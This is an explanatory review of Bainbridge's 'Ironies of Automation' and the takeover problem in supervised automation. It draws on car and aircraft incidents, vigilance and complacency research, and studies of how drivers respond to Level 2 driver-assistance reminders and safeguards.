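# Ironies of automation and the takeover problem in supervised driving and flying

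## Bainbridge's argument and the supervisor's job

In supervised automation, a machine does a task and a person is responsible for watching it or taking over from it. Airline pilots and the operators of power stations and chemical plants have worked this way for decades, and many drivers now do so in ordinary cars. In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this arrangement leaves the person with the hardest parts of the work while taking away the practice and attention those parts demand. In practice, this difficulty takes the form of the takeover problem, in which someone who has not been doing a task must suddenly do it well.

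For example, on the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, eastern China, while its driving-assistance feature steered and controlled the speed. Roadworks had diverted traffic into the opposite lane, with barriers in place. Xiaomi later released a log of the last minutes, which Zhu set out second by second in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*. At 22:44:24 the car warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down. A second later the driver took control, turned the wheel 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake pedal to 31%. One to three seconds after that, the car hit a concrete barrier at an estimated 97 km/h, and all three people in it died.

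One second is a quick reaction, but the braking was weak. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* put hard braking at about 60% pedal pressure, and an engineer interviewed for the article called a sudden steering movement at that speed extremely dangerous. By then the feature had been engaged for 17 minutes. Lew (2025), in *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash*, reported that the car had issued alerts because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel. These details come from the manufacturer's preliminary data, and the car's owner was sceptical of the company's statement. Perhaps nobody could have avoided the barrier at that point, since a car at 116 km/h covers about 32 metres every second. The more telling comparison is with a driver who had been steering through the roadworks all along and was already looking for barriers.

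### Driving levels, autopilots and the stages of a takeover

The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The person is a supervisor at two of them. At Level 2, the automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must be available to take over on request. *Levels of Automation*, by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor", whereas at Level 3 the system drives. From Level 4 upwards, the car can bring itself to a safe condition without help, so the person is a passenger. According to TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025), all the driver-assistance technology available in China at the time of the crash was Level 2 or lower, so the person at the wheel of the SU7 was still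 the driver and had a duty to stay fully attentive.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind these levels, specifies exactly what each person must do. At Level 2 the driver must monitor the feature, correct its mistakes and do the rest of the driving. At Level 3 the person need only be "receptive", meaning reliably able to turn their attention to a request or an obvious fault. A Level 3 user should feel it and step in if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to one side, but isn't expected to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror. The standard assigns these roles according to how the feature is designed, whatever people actually do, so a driver who stops monitoring the road still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. That is a sensible way to write a standard, but it leaves open whether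 ordinary people can perform the role for an hour at a stretch.

In an airliner, the autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a course, an altitude or a descent path, and the autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a chosen airspeed. The flight management computer stores the route as a series of waypoints and directs the autopilot along them, so much of the pilots' work is entering the plan and checking that the aircraft follows it.

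All of these devices can return control to the crew (a handback), sometimes without notice. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes a case involving a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco. Strauch, who worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, took part in the investigation. The aircraft lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side, and the autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against it. When it could correct no further, the autopilot sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft fell into a steep spiral dive. The pilots regained control seconds before the aircraft would have hit the sea, and they landed it safely despite the damage.

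A takeover is the person's resumption of control, whether or not the machine asked for it. Its five stages are watching, noticing that something is wrong, understanding what it is, acting, and stabilising the vehicle. A takeover request is the system's signal to resume control. Takeover time runs from that request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the person's first control action. The time budget runs from the request to the moment the person must be in control. In the SU7 crash, the takeover time was about one second, and the impact came two to four seconds after the alert. TechNode compared this with Chinese government guidelines from September 2024, which suggested at least ten seconds between a car's warning and the driver resuming control.

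Takeover time is measured only up to the first action, so it can be short even when the takeover fails. The action also has to be the right one, and that depends on situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next). A driver who has been looking elsewhere can grab the wheel before knowing any of this.

### What the designer leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is a five-page "brief paper" in the control engineering journal *Automatica*. Bainbridge, who worked at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an operator in a control room keeps a process within limits, and took some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that leads to the opposite of the expected result.

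Bainbridge starts with the designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and wants to remove that operator from the system. She observed that designers make errors too, and that these errors can be a major source of operating problems. The greater problem is that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator whatever they could not think how to automate. They do not select these remaining tasks to suit human abilities, and often nobody has thought about how to support the person who must do them.

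Automation leaves the operator with two jobs: monitoring the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either taking over or calling someone more experienced. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and the knowledge to work out what has failed.

Manual skill fades without use, and Bainbridge thought that its finer parts, gain and timing, suffer most. Gain is the size of a correction relative to the error it is meant to fix. Suppose an operator sees an error *e* and makes a correction of *K* times that error, leaving an error of (1 − *K*)*e*. With *K* = 1, the error disappears. With *K* = 1.5, it changes sign and halves at each correction, so the process swings back and forth before it settles. With *K* above 2, each swing is larger than the last. Late corrections do similar damage because the error has already changed by the time the operator makes them.

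Bainbridge cited studies of plant operators who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators made very few actions and the output moved there smoothly, whereas with inexperienced operators it oscillated around the target. An expert can act "open loop", making the right movement from knowledge of the process without waiting to see each result. An operator who has lost this skill must act, wait and correct, which adds to the workload and makes faults harder to diagnose, because a strange reading may come from the fault or from the operator's own misjudged action. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one. Since a takeover usually happens when something has already gone wrong, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

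Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Bainbridge gave the example of a school subject that her readers had once passed an examination in and then forgotten. People develop useful knowledge of a process partly by trying things and seeing the results. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace this, because without practical exercises trainees lack a framework for understanding the theory and don't get used to recalling it when they need it.

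Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs a picture of the present state of the process, which Bainbridge called working storage. Besides current readings, it includes the operator's predictions, the decisions already taken and the actions planned next, so it takes time to assemble. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Somebody who has to take over at once from an automatic controller doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information. This part of her argument bears most directly on cars, where the driver may have only a few seconds to build that picture.

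### Why watching is also hard

Bainbridge objected to treating monitoring as an easier job that a less skilled person could do. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She argued that an automatic alarm must therefore do the basic monitoring. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not closely watch a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

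Her next objection, which would hold even for an operator who never tired, was that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person can, using more variables and more precise criteria. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge in general terms whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear by what standard the person should accept or reject those decisions.

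That conclusion is stronger for some tasks than for others. A driver cannot follow a lane-keeping system's calculations but can easily see the car leaving its lane. Bainbridge allowed for something like this later in the paper, when she discussed computers that check people. She preferred checking the effects of people's actions to checking their sequence, because an effect can be right or wrong whatever strategy produced it. Supervising automation becomes nearly impossible when the effects appear too late to correct, or when judging them takes as much expertise as making the decision.

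She also argued that a supervisor's job can be "very boring but very responsible" while offering no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility demands. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. This single anecdote suggests that some operators understood they were losing their skills.

Bainbridge wrote that the supervisors of the first generation of automated plants had once run those processes by hand. There was some concern that the plants depended on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have. If so, early experience with a new kind of automation makes it look more successful than it will be later, because its first supervisors learned their trade before it arrived.

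Bainbridge's other remark describes what she called "perhaps" the final irony. Frequent failures keep operators in practice, since each alarm makes them think about the process and control it. Operators get little practice when a system hardly ever needs help. The most successful automation may therefore need the greatest investment in training, even though a manager looking at its record would see the least reason to pay for it.

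### Her remedies

Bainbridge did not recommend going back to manual control. She thought the right remedy for a plant depended on how fast the process changes, how often it fails and how much it costs to stop, among other things. She also pointed out a difficulty with nearly everything she proposed.

For monitoring, Bainbridge wanted alarms, if necessary alarms on the alarms, and some automatic analysis to lead the operator to the right part of the plant. She warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Displays that show target values alongside the actual ones can help. But a computer that can generate the targets could also compare them with the actual values, and operators will not watch a screen for a failure they think very unlikely.

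Bainbridge also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A controller that compensates for a developing fault hides it, since the readings stay normal until the controller can no longer correct for it. She regarded graceful degradation, the gradual loss of performance under strain that engineers often praise, as a defect in a machine under human supervision. The 747SP incident fits her description closely. The autopilot's increasing corrections masked the effect of the failed engine, and the aircraft was already hard to recover by the time the pilots took over. She proposed that the automation monitor the variables for unusual movement and report it early.

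Bainbridge argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions one by one, the computer should make them by methods, and at a pace, that the person can follow. She accepted that this may be technically less efficient. The drawback is considerable, because a machine limited to human speed and human criteria loses part of the advantage it was installed to provide. But if operators can't follow how the computer reached a result they disagree with, they can't trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement begins.

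To keep operators' skills alive, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. "If this suggestion is laughable", she wrote, they must have simulator practice. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general problem-solving strategies as well as drilled responses. Written procedures cannot cover unforeseen faults either, and she noted that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

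Bainbridge argued that a failing plant should shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot do this, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If it fails somewhat faster, thoroughly practised responses may provide that time. For failures within seconds, she required a reliable automatic response.

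The last part of the paper deals with computers that help a person who stays in control, by giving advice, catching errors or lightening the load. Some of the results Bainbridge reported there favor automation. In one experiment people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a busier cockpit simulator overall performance was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots facing an emergency in the aircraft itself planned more when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think. So although automation can make people lose track of the process, in some situations it gives them time to understand it.

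### What she argued and what she could cite

Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own in the paper. Some of her claims have stronger support than others, but they follow so naturally from one another that readers can easily mistake them all for findings.

Bainbridge's best-supported claims were that experienced and inexperienced operators differ and that attention declines during a quiet watch, for which she could cite earlier studies. Her discussion of working storage drew on her own research into how operators think. Her claim that checking a computer can make matters worse rested on one result, presented orally at a symposium, in which people using a computer aid performed worse because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She offered no measurement of how fast manual control skills fade, and no comparison between operators who had once run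 a plant by hand and those who never had. She concluded that the monitor's task is impossible by reasoning from what computers are for. She also reached the final irony by reasoning, and her wording shows that she knew this.

The studies she cited mostly dealt with a single stage. For instance, the finding that inexperienced people control badly shows what a takeover would look like if monitoring turned experts back into novices, but not whether monitoring does this or how many months it takes. Her paper is best read as a chain of plausible mechanisms, some well supported by 1983, whose combined effect nobody had measured.

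### Reception

The paper appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Strauch recounts that designers, managers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems because operator errors were found to have contributed to the accident. Bainbridge was among several writers who explained why removing operators would make things worse. Earlier researchers had often modelled the operator as another component with predictable behaviour. Few had recognised that automation changes the operator's role so much that new kinds of error appear.

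By November 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing Bainbridge's paper, compared with 564 citing Wiener and Curry's 1980 article on flight-deck automation, which had raised many of the same worries. In *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) concluded that heavier dependence on technology calls for more highly skilled and practised people as the last line of defence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use "irony" to mean a solution that worsens the problem it was meant to solve, and they extend the idea to training, procedures and design. They argue that attempts to suppress the variability of human work remove what fills the gaps in a design.

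Strauch tested Bainbridge's statements by comparing them with accidents. The closest match is an accident on a cruise ship. Its captain and a senior colleague had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system and then raised the steering limit to silence alarms. They left the bridge to the second mate, who didn't know about these settings. When the ship began to turn more and more sharply, he followed the usual advice and switched off the automation to steer by hand. His corrections made each swing larger than the one before, until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees. Of the 4,454 people on board, 298 were injured.

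The oscillation is just what Bainbridge had described, but its cause is less certain. Strauch stresses that the mate did not know what the automation had been set to do, which suggests that the mate lacked a picture of the current state. His account does not establish that the mate had once steered well and lost the skill. The whole method is limited, because an investigator who searches accident reports for cases that resemble a theory will find some, and the reports leave out the takeovers that went well. Accidents of this kind show that Bainbridge's mechanisms occur, but not how often.

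Strauch also misreads Bainbridge in places. Where she calls for a "reliable automatic response" to very fast failures, he takes her to want operators whose reactions have become automatic. She was talking about equipment, since she goes on to say that this response is necessary whatever the investment, and that without it nobody should build the process if a failure would be unacceptable.

The decline in serious accidents, which Strauch himself reports, is the hardest fact to reconcile with a pessimistic reading. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were common in the United States. When Strauch wrote, the country's most recent fatal accident to a commercial jet was in 2013, and serious accidents had become rarer in refineries and nuclear power stations too. He credits better equipment, including systems that warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft, and better procedures,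 oversight and training.

This does not refute Bainbridge. The rate of accidents from failed takeovers is *f* × *q*, where *f* is how often a person has to step in and *q* is the chance that the person then fails, and her argument concerns only *q*. Suppose automation reduces *f* from 100 to 10 per million hours while *q* rises from 1% to 5%. These accidents then fall from one per million hours to one every two million, even though each takeover is five times as likely to fail. Better automation can therefore make supervisors worse at taking over, as Bainbridge argued, and still save lives. It can also do harm if *f* falls only a little while *q* rises.

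Strauch concluded that the ironies remain unresolved and will probably stay so. He reasoned that because no developer can guarantee a fault-free system, the public will insist on keeping a human in the loop, and the ironies will persist as long as one is there. He quotes the engineer Mica Endsley as saying that the more reliable and robust the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. But the ironies persist partly because nobody applied some of the remedies. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying, thirty years after Bainbridge had recommended some manual control in every shift. Strauch also assumes that the person must remain as the backup, which is no longer true wherever a machine can bring itself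 to a safe stop.

### Claims that evidence can test

Separated from one another, her mechanisms yield predictions that experiments, accident records and data from everyday use can confirm or contradict.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Supervisors detect fewer rare problems as a watch goes on, and check a system less the longer it has worked | Detection that stays level over long watches and long runs of reliable service |
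| People notice a failure later when they monitor than when they control, above all if the automation hides it | Equal detection of unannounced failures in both roles |
| A person who takes over with little time controls badly even after reacting fast | Steering and braking as good after a short warning as after a long one |
| A sudden handback in abnormal conditions leads to misdiagnosis and excessive corrections | Crews that usually diagnose and stabilise at once |
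| Manual and diagnostic skills fade in people who only supervise, and those who never worked by hand start lower | Skills that survive years without practice |
| A person cannot reliably check, as it happens, a machine that decides faster or better | Reviewers who catch most wrong decisions at the machine's own pace |

The last prediction would apply equally outside vehicles, for example to someone who approves the actions of an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps. One prediction can also hold where another fails. A driver may watch the road faithfully and still get too little warning, and a pilot with excellent manual skills may misread the situation. Remedies are also specific to each problem. A louder alarm helps a person notice a fault but doesn't improve how strongly or how promptly they correct it.

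## Keeping the supervisor's attention on the task

Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour goes back to research on military radar operators. The Royal Air Force had asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well these operators stayed attentive, and in 1948 he published a laboratory version of their job, the clock test. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. Detection accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly until the end. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement.

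Mackworth also found that shorter watches, breaks, feedback on performance and, for a while, amphetamines helped offset the loss. Performance could evidently recover quickly, which suggests that it had declined because of a lapse in effort or alertness more than tired eyes.

Attention to a monitoring task declines over time. People also check a system less when it has usually worked, which is known as automation complacency. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Their participants had to detect failures of an automated system while doing other work. The system's reliability was constant in one condition and varied in the other. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. When monitoring was the only task, however, participants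 detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

That last result suggests that complacency is mostly about how people divide their attention. Someone with other things to do stops attending to a machine that behaves predictably, which is reasonable until the machine fails. This explanation fits the clock test less well, because people there had nothing else to do and their detection still declined. The difference may be due to the signals, since a double step of a pointer is brief and easy to miss even for someone who is trying to catch it.

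The psychologist Peter Hancock doubted that the vigilance decrement reveals a limit of human attention. In his 2013 paper *In Search of Vigilance*, he asked how far laboratories create the psychological processes they identify. He called such processes "iatrogenic", the medical term for harm caused by treatment. On his account, the decrement reflects growing inattention in people who are made to monitor, rather than a shrinking capacity to attend.

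Researchers have since found the decrement in work that looks much less artificial than the clock test, including detecting intrusions into computer networks, operating partly automated trains and controlling industrial processes. The effect is therefore not limited to the clock test. But these tasks are also enforced monitoring, so the findings don't answer Hancock's deeper objection that the job itself produces the inattention. Supervised automation is enforced monitoring too, so its designers face the same problem even if he is right. Hancock connected the phenomenon with modern technical environments, and in *On The Nature Of Vigilance* (2017) he expected sustained attention to become more important as automation spreads. His objection matters most for the choice of remedy, because if the inattention is a response to the job, changing the job should work better than urging people to concentrate.

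### What airline pilots think about

Pilots have far more training than laboratory volunteers and far more at stake. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of about 11,000 flying hours, fly a simulated arrival into New York's JFK airport. The aircraft had to cross two points on the route at a set altitude, one of them also at a set speed. Pilots could let the flight management computer plan and fly the descent, or decide for themselves when to start down and dial in each altitude and speed.

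Every two minutes, the experimenter asked each pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else about the flight (such as planning ahead) or something unrelated, such as dinner. Thoughts about the task at hand made up 50% of the answers when the pilots managed more of the descent themselves, but 27% when the computer managed it. Planning and other broader thoughts about the flight rose from 29% to 56%, a shift that advocates of cockpit automation had always promised.

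The share of pilots' thoughts that were unrelated to the flight hardly differed between the two levels of automation (18% with more, 21% with less). It depended instead on how well the flight was going. When pilots were on course to meet an altitude or speed requirement, 21% of their thoughts were unrelated, compared with 7% when they were missing one. The share was 25% when neither pilot was operating the automation's controls and 2% when one of them was.

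Only 24 of the 144 answers came from pilots using the lower level of automation, and only 28 from pilots who were missing a requirement. The pilots also chose the level themselves, so the situation may have influenced both their choice and their thoughts. Across the whole experiment, 18% of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with the 30% or so of waking life that earlier research had found for people in general. But the pilots were flying a short, demanding arrival and knew that somebody was evaluating them, and Casner and Schooler expected minds to wander more on a long flight.

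A later study by the same two researchers supports that expectation. According to UC Santa Barbara, the pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to 50% of the time and often missed events in the flight as a result. Talking to air traffic control and configuring the aircraft's systems also made them miss events, so giving a bored supervisor more to do does not by itself solve the problem.

Casner and Schooler warned that "working the bugs out" of cockpit automation might only lead pilots to think more about unrelated things, a concern similar to Bainbridge's final irony. They also pointed to a simple remedy, though one that isn't available to a person driving alone. In an earlier experiment, Casner had found that even perfunctory conversation between pilots about where they were and where they were going undid the loss of awareness that came with advanced navigation equipment.

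### A month with Level 2

A driver using Level 2 automation has little or no special training and usually has a phone within reach. To see what such drivers do, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers for a month and filmed them. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 Boston-area drivers of Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Analysts watched video of motorway driving and recorded when each driver was using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects. Dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table gives the share of driving time each group spent on these distractions.

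| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In their first two weeks, the 20 drivers who took part before the second update were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. Over the next two weeks, their distraction with the system on more than tripled. A study that ended after the first two weeks might therefore have suggested that Level 2 makes people more careful. The last nine drivers to take part were distracted for almost a third of the time throughout.

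Reagan and colleagues could not say why the last group differed. Those drivers had newer software, but the researchers had also recruited them for regular motorway driving and given them training that emphasised the system's benefits.

The rise in distraction in the earlier groups is based on very little driving with Pilot Assist. In the second fortnight, the ten drivers who took part before the updates used it for a total of one hour, and the ten who took part between the updates used it for about 36 minutes. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reported that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but for the earlier groups this was true only in the second fortnight. Over the whole month, weighted by hours, both earlier groups were distracted about 11% of the time with the system on, compared with 14% and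 12% when driving by hand. The last group drove with the system on for nearly 26 hours, so its high level of distraction is the best supported of these results, although it showed no increase over time.

The figures on hands-off driving need similar care. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covered the earliest Volvo group. Its corrected version reported that these drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the 2024 analysis of the same group, the odds were about 17 times those of manual driving but about ten times those of the group's first two weeks. Hands-off time with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, which is a real change in habit, but these drivers still had a hand on the wheel almost all the time.

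### How drivers adapt to reminders

Most Level 2 systems have attention reminders, which warn the driver when the car's sensors detect signs of disengagement. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 first-time users of partial automation, who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers set off 3,858 reminders over 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot engaged.

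Between the first week and the fourth, reminders that ended at the initial visual stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and when they had to respond. Around initial reminders, they spent more of their time with both hands off the wheel (up 33 percentage points), looking off the road (up nine), and on activities unrelated to driving (up nine). They still took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but they took it off again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

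An initial reminder lasted about 3.5 seconds on average in the first week and 3.1 in the fourth. Multiplying the rates by the average durations and adding the escalated reminders gives about 16 minutes of active warnings per 1,000 miles at the start and 17 at the end. The total changed little because drivers had more short lapses but fewer long ones.

### Sensors, timing, escalation and lockout

A designer first has to choose what to measure. The Autopilot version in this study used a torque sensor, which registers a turning force on the steering wheel. A knee can produce enough force to register, while a hand resting on the wheel may not. In 52% of the initial reminders where the driver's hands were visible to analysts, at least one hand was already on the wheel. Drivers stopped about two-thirds of all reminders by nudging the wheel, including 126 times with a knee or another part of the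 body. They stopped another 14% by turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which the system also accepted as a sign of engagement. None of these actions requires looking at the road. Other cars have touch sensors in the wheel, so drivers don't need to nudge it, but these sensors still measure only contact.

A camera facing the driver comes closer to measuring attention, since it can track the direction of the head or eyes. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes how General Motors' Super Cruise uses one to check that the driver is watching the road, while allowing hands off the wheel for long periods. Cameras also have weaknesses. For IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), engineers covered the lens, hid the driver's face and had the driver look down. In hands-free systems,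 they also had the driver hold a phone-sized foam block in both hands. Ford's systems issued an alert immediately when the engineers covered the lens or the face, but did not detect that the driver's hands were occupied. BMW's did not react to a covered lens or face. Even a perfect camera can't distinguish a driver who is watching the traffic from one who is facing it but thinking about something else, as some of the pilots were.

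Designers must also choose when to warn the driver. IIHS wants two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within ten seconds of the driver looking away or being unready to steer. By 20 seconds, the system should add another kind or start an emergency slowdown. At 116 km/h, the speed of the SU7 in Anhui, a car covers about 320 metres in ten seconds. Lexus's Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. However, seven of the 14 systems tested did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. An earlier warning leaves less time for a lapse, but if the sensor is poor, people who are already holding the wheel also get more reminders. Another drawback of a fixed interval is that drivers can learn it. Mueller and colleagues suggested that reminders could start sooner and escalate faster for a driver who keeps triggering them, but they had not tested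 this.

Escalation usually starts gently to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving or braking hard. Autopilot began with a small icon, a text message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. This silent stage could last 15 seconds, and it does little to alert a driver who is looking at a phone. A red icon and a short tone followed, then two tones, and finally a continuous tone while the car slowed down. Slowing down gets the attention of a driver who has been ignoring the alerts and makes a collision less severe if the driver is unconscious, but it also leaves a slow car in moving traffic. IIHS requires the slowdown to begin within 35 seconds, by which time a car at 116 km/h has gone more than a kilometre.

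The last resort is a lockout, which prevents the driver from using the automation for the rest of the trip. Autopilot imposed 16 lockouts in the month, nine in the first week and one in the last. Mueller and colleagues concluded that lockouts deter serious misuse. The decline is consistent with that conclusion, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the evidence comes largely from one person's learning. Three of the four drivers who experienced a lockout tried to switch Autopilot back on, two of them within as little as two seconds, perhaps because they had not understood the message. The sensor may also have contributed to the lockouts, since in eight of the nine where analysts could see the driver's hands, the hands were already on the wheel when the first alert began.

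Another approach is to leave the driver some of the steering. In some cars, lane centering switches off whenever the driver turns the wheel, which makes stepping in a nuisance. In others, it stays on and steers together with the driver. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Owners whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would drive hands-free in situations that most people would find unnerving. The survey recorded what people said they would do, not what they did, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways. Still, shared steering gives the driver back a small part of the task, which is the kind of remedy that Hancock's objection supports.

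### Ratings and rules

When IIHS published its ratings in March 2024, it rated only Lexus's Teammate "acceptable". It rated two systems "marginal" and 11 "poor". No system met all the requirements for monitoring the driver. Four met all the requirements for reminders, and only General Motors' system met all the requirements for emergencies, which include the slowdown, the lockout and calling for help. IIHS argued that the fixes were already available, some of them through a software update, because at least one system did well in each category. The ratings apply to the particular models and software tested, and the two Tesla systems were running software that predated a recall in December 2023.

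Manufacturers can still win IIHS's highest award without good safeguards against driver inattention. The criteria in IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) cover crash tests, headlights and frontal crash prevention, but not how well a car keeps its driver attentive. A redesigned Tesla Model Y met these criteria in September 2026.

Regulators elsewhere have gone further than ratings. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", which are in effect Level 2. It requires these systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to give escalating warnings if the driver is not. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations. In July 2026 the European Union began to require a camera that watches the driver's face (Popa, 2026, *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*). The camera operates for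 the whole journey, so the rule covers people driving by hand as well as people supervising automation. The rule determines which sensor manufacturers use, but they still need a good way to regain the driver's attention.

### Whether reminders restore gaze and prevent crashes

The reminders in the Tesla study did not make drivers look at the road more. Drivers looked at the road or the mirrors 77% of the time before an initial reminder, 56% while it was active and 74% afterwards. The reminder drew their eyes away from the traffic for a few seconds because it appeared on the central screen, where glances rose from 12% to 32%. With escalated reminders, drivers looked at the road or the mirrors 62% of the time before, 45% during and 50% after, but analysts could code gaze in only 30 of the 72 cases and the differences were not statistically significant.

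This finding applies to a system whose reminders drivers could stop by nudging the wheel, which they did. A camera-based reminder that stops only when the driver looks up should work better, at least briefly. Neither the Tesla study nor the Volvo study tested how long such a glance lasts or how much the driver takes in.

The link to crashes is weaker still. In manual driving, the risk of a crash rises the longer a driver looks away, so replacing long lapses with short ones could help. But IIHS pointed out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. Mueller and colleagues did not try to measure a difference in crashes, and their 14 drivers and 12,161 miles would have been far too few to show one. Reagan and colleagues thought it unclear whether people are safer with partial automation than driving by hand. Eating a sandwich should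 be less dangerous when the car is holding its lane, but drivers may then do it more often. By 2020, insurance claims had shown no clear benefit from lane centering. Some drivers also crash while looking straight at the road, so keeping their eyes on it would not prevent every crash.

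## Noticing a failure that sets off no alarm

In a silent failure, the automation can no longer handle the situation but gives no alarm or takeover request. Even a supervisor who keeps watching must then notice the problem, judge that the automation will not correct it, and act. A takeover request makes the first two steps unnecessary and marks when the person needs to start responding. Without one, time spent in doubt leaves less time to steer or brake.

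Deciding whether to take over is hard because a working system and a failed one look the same for a while. Suppose a car's adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, normally starts braking four seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle. With five seconds to go, it hasn't braked, whether or not its sensors have detected the vehicle. A driver who waits for proof of failure has less than four seconds left to respond. Someone driving by hand could have started slowing down much earlier, because they weren't expecting the car to do it.

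### Drivers who hit an obstacle they were looking at

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) recreated this situation on a test track near Gothenburg. Their 106 volunteers were Volvo Cars employees whose jobs did not involve driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly as it followed a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag.

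In the first of three experiments, the XC90 avoided the obstacle by itself. In the other two, with 76 drivers, it neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen had read detailed instructions about their duty to supervise and intervene. The other 60 had received classroom training about a week earlier, with videos of the behaviour expected of them and examples of what the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. All 76 knew they could override the automation at any time by steering or braking. They received messages to look ahead if they looked away too often or for too long, and half of the classroom group also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

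The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, as the car passed over a crest, but the lead car then hid it until about three seconds before impact. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit it while looking at it. The reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to mistaken expectations, arguing that these drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act. In interviews, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although their instructions had told them otherwise.

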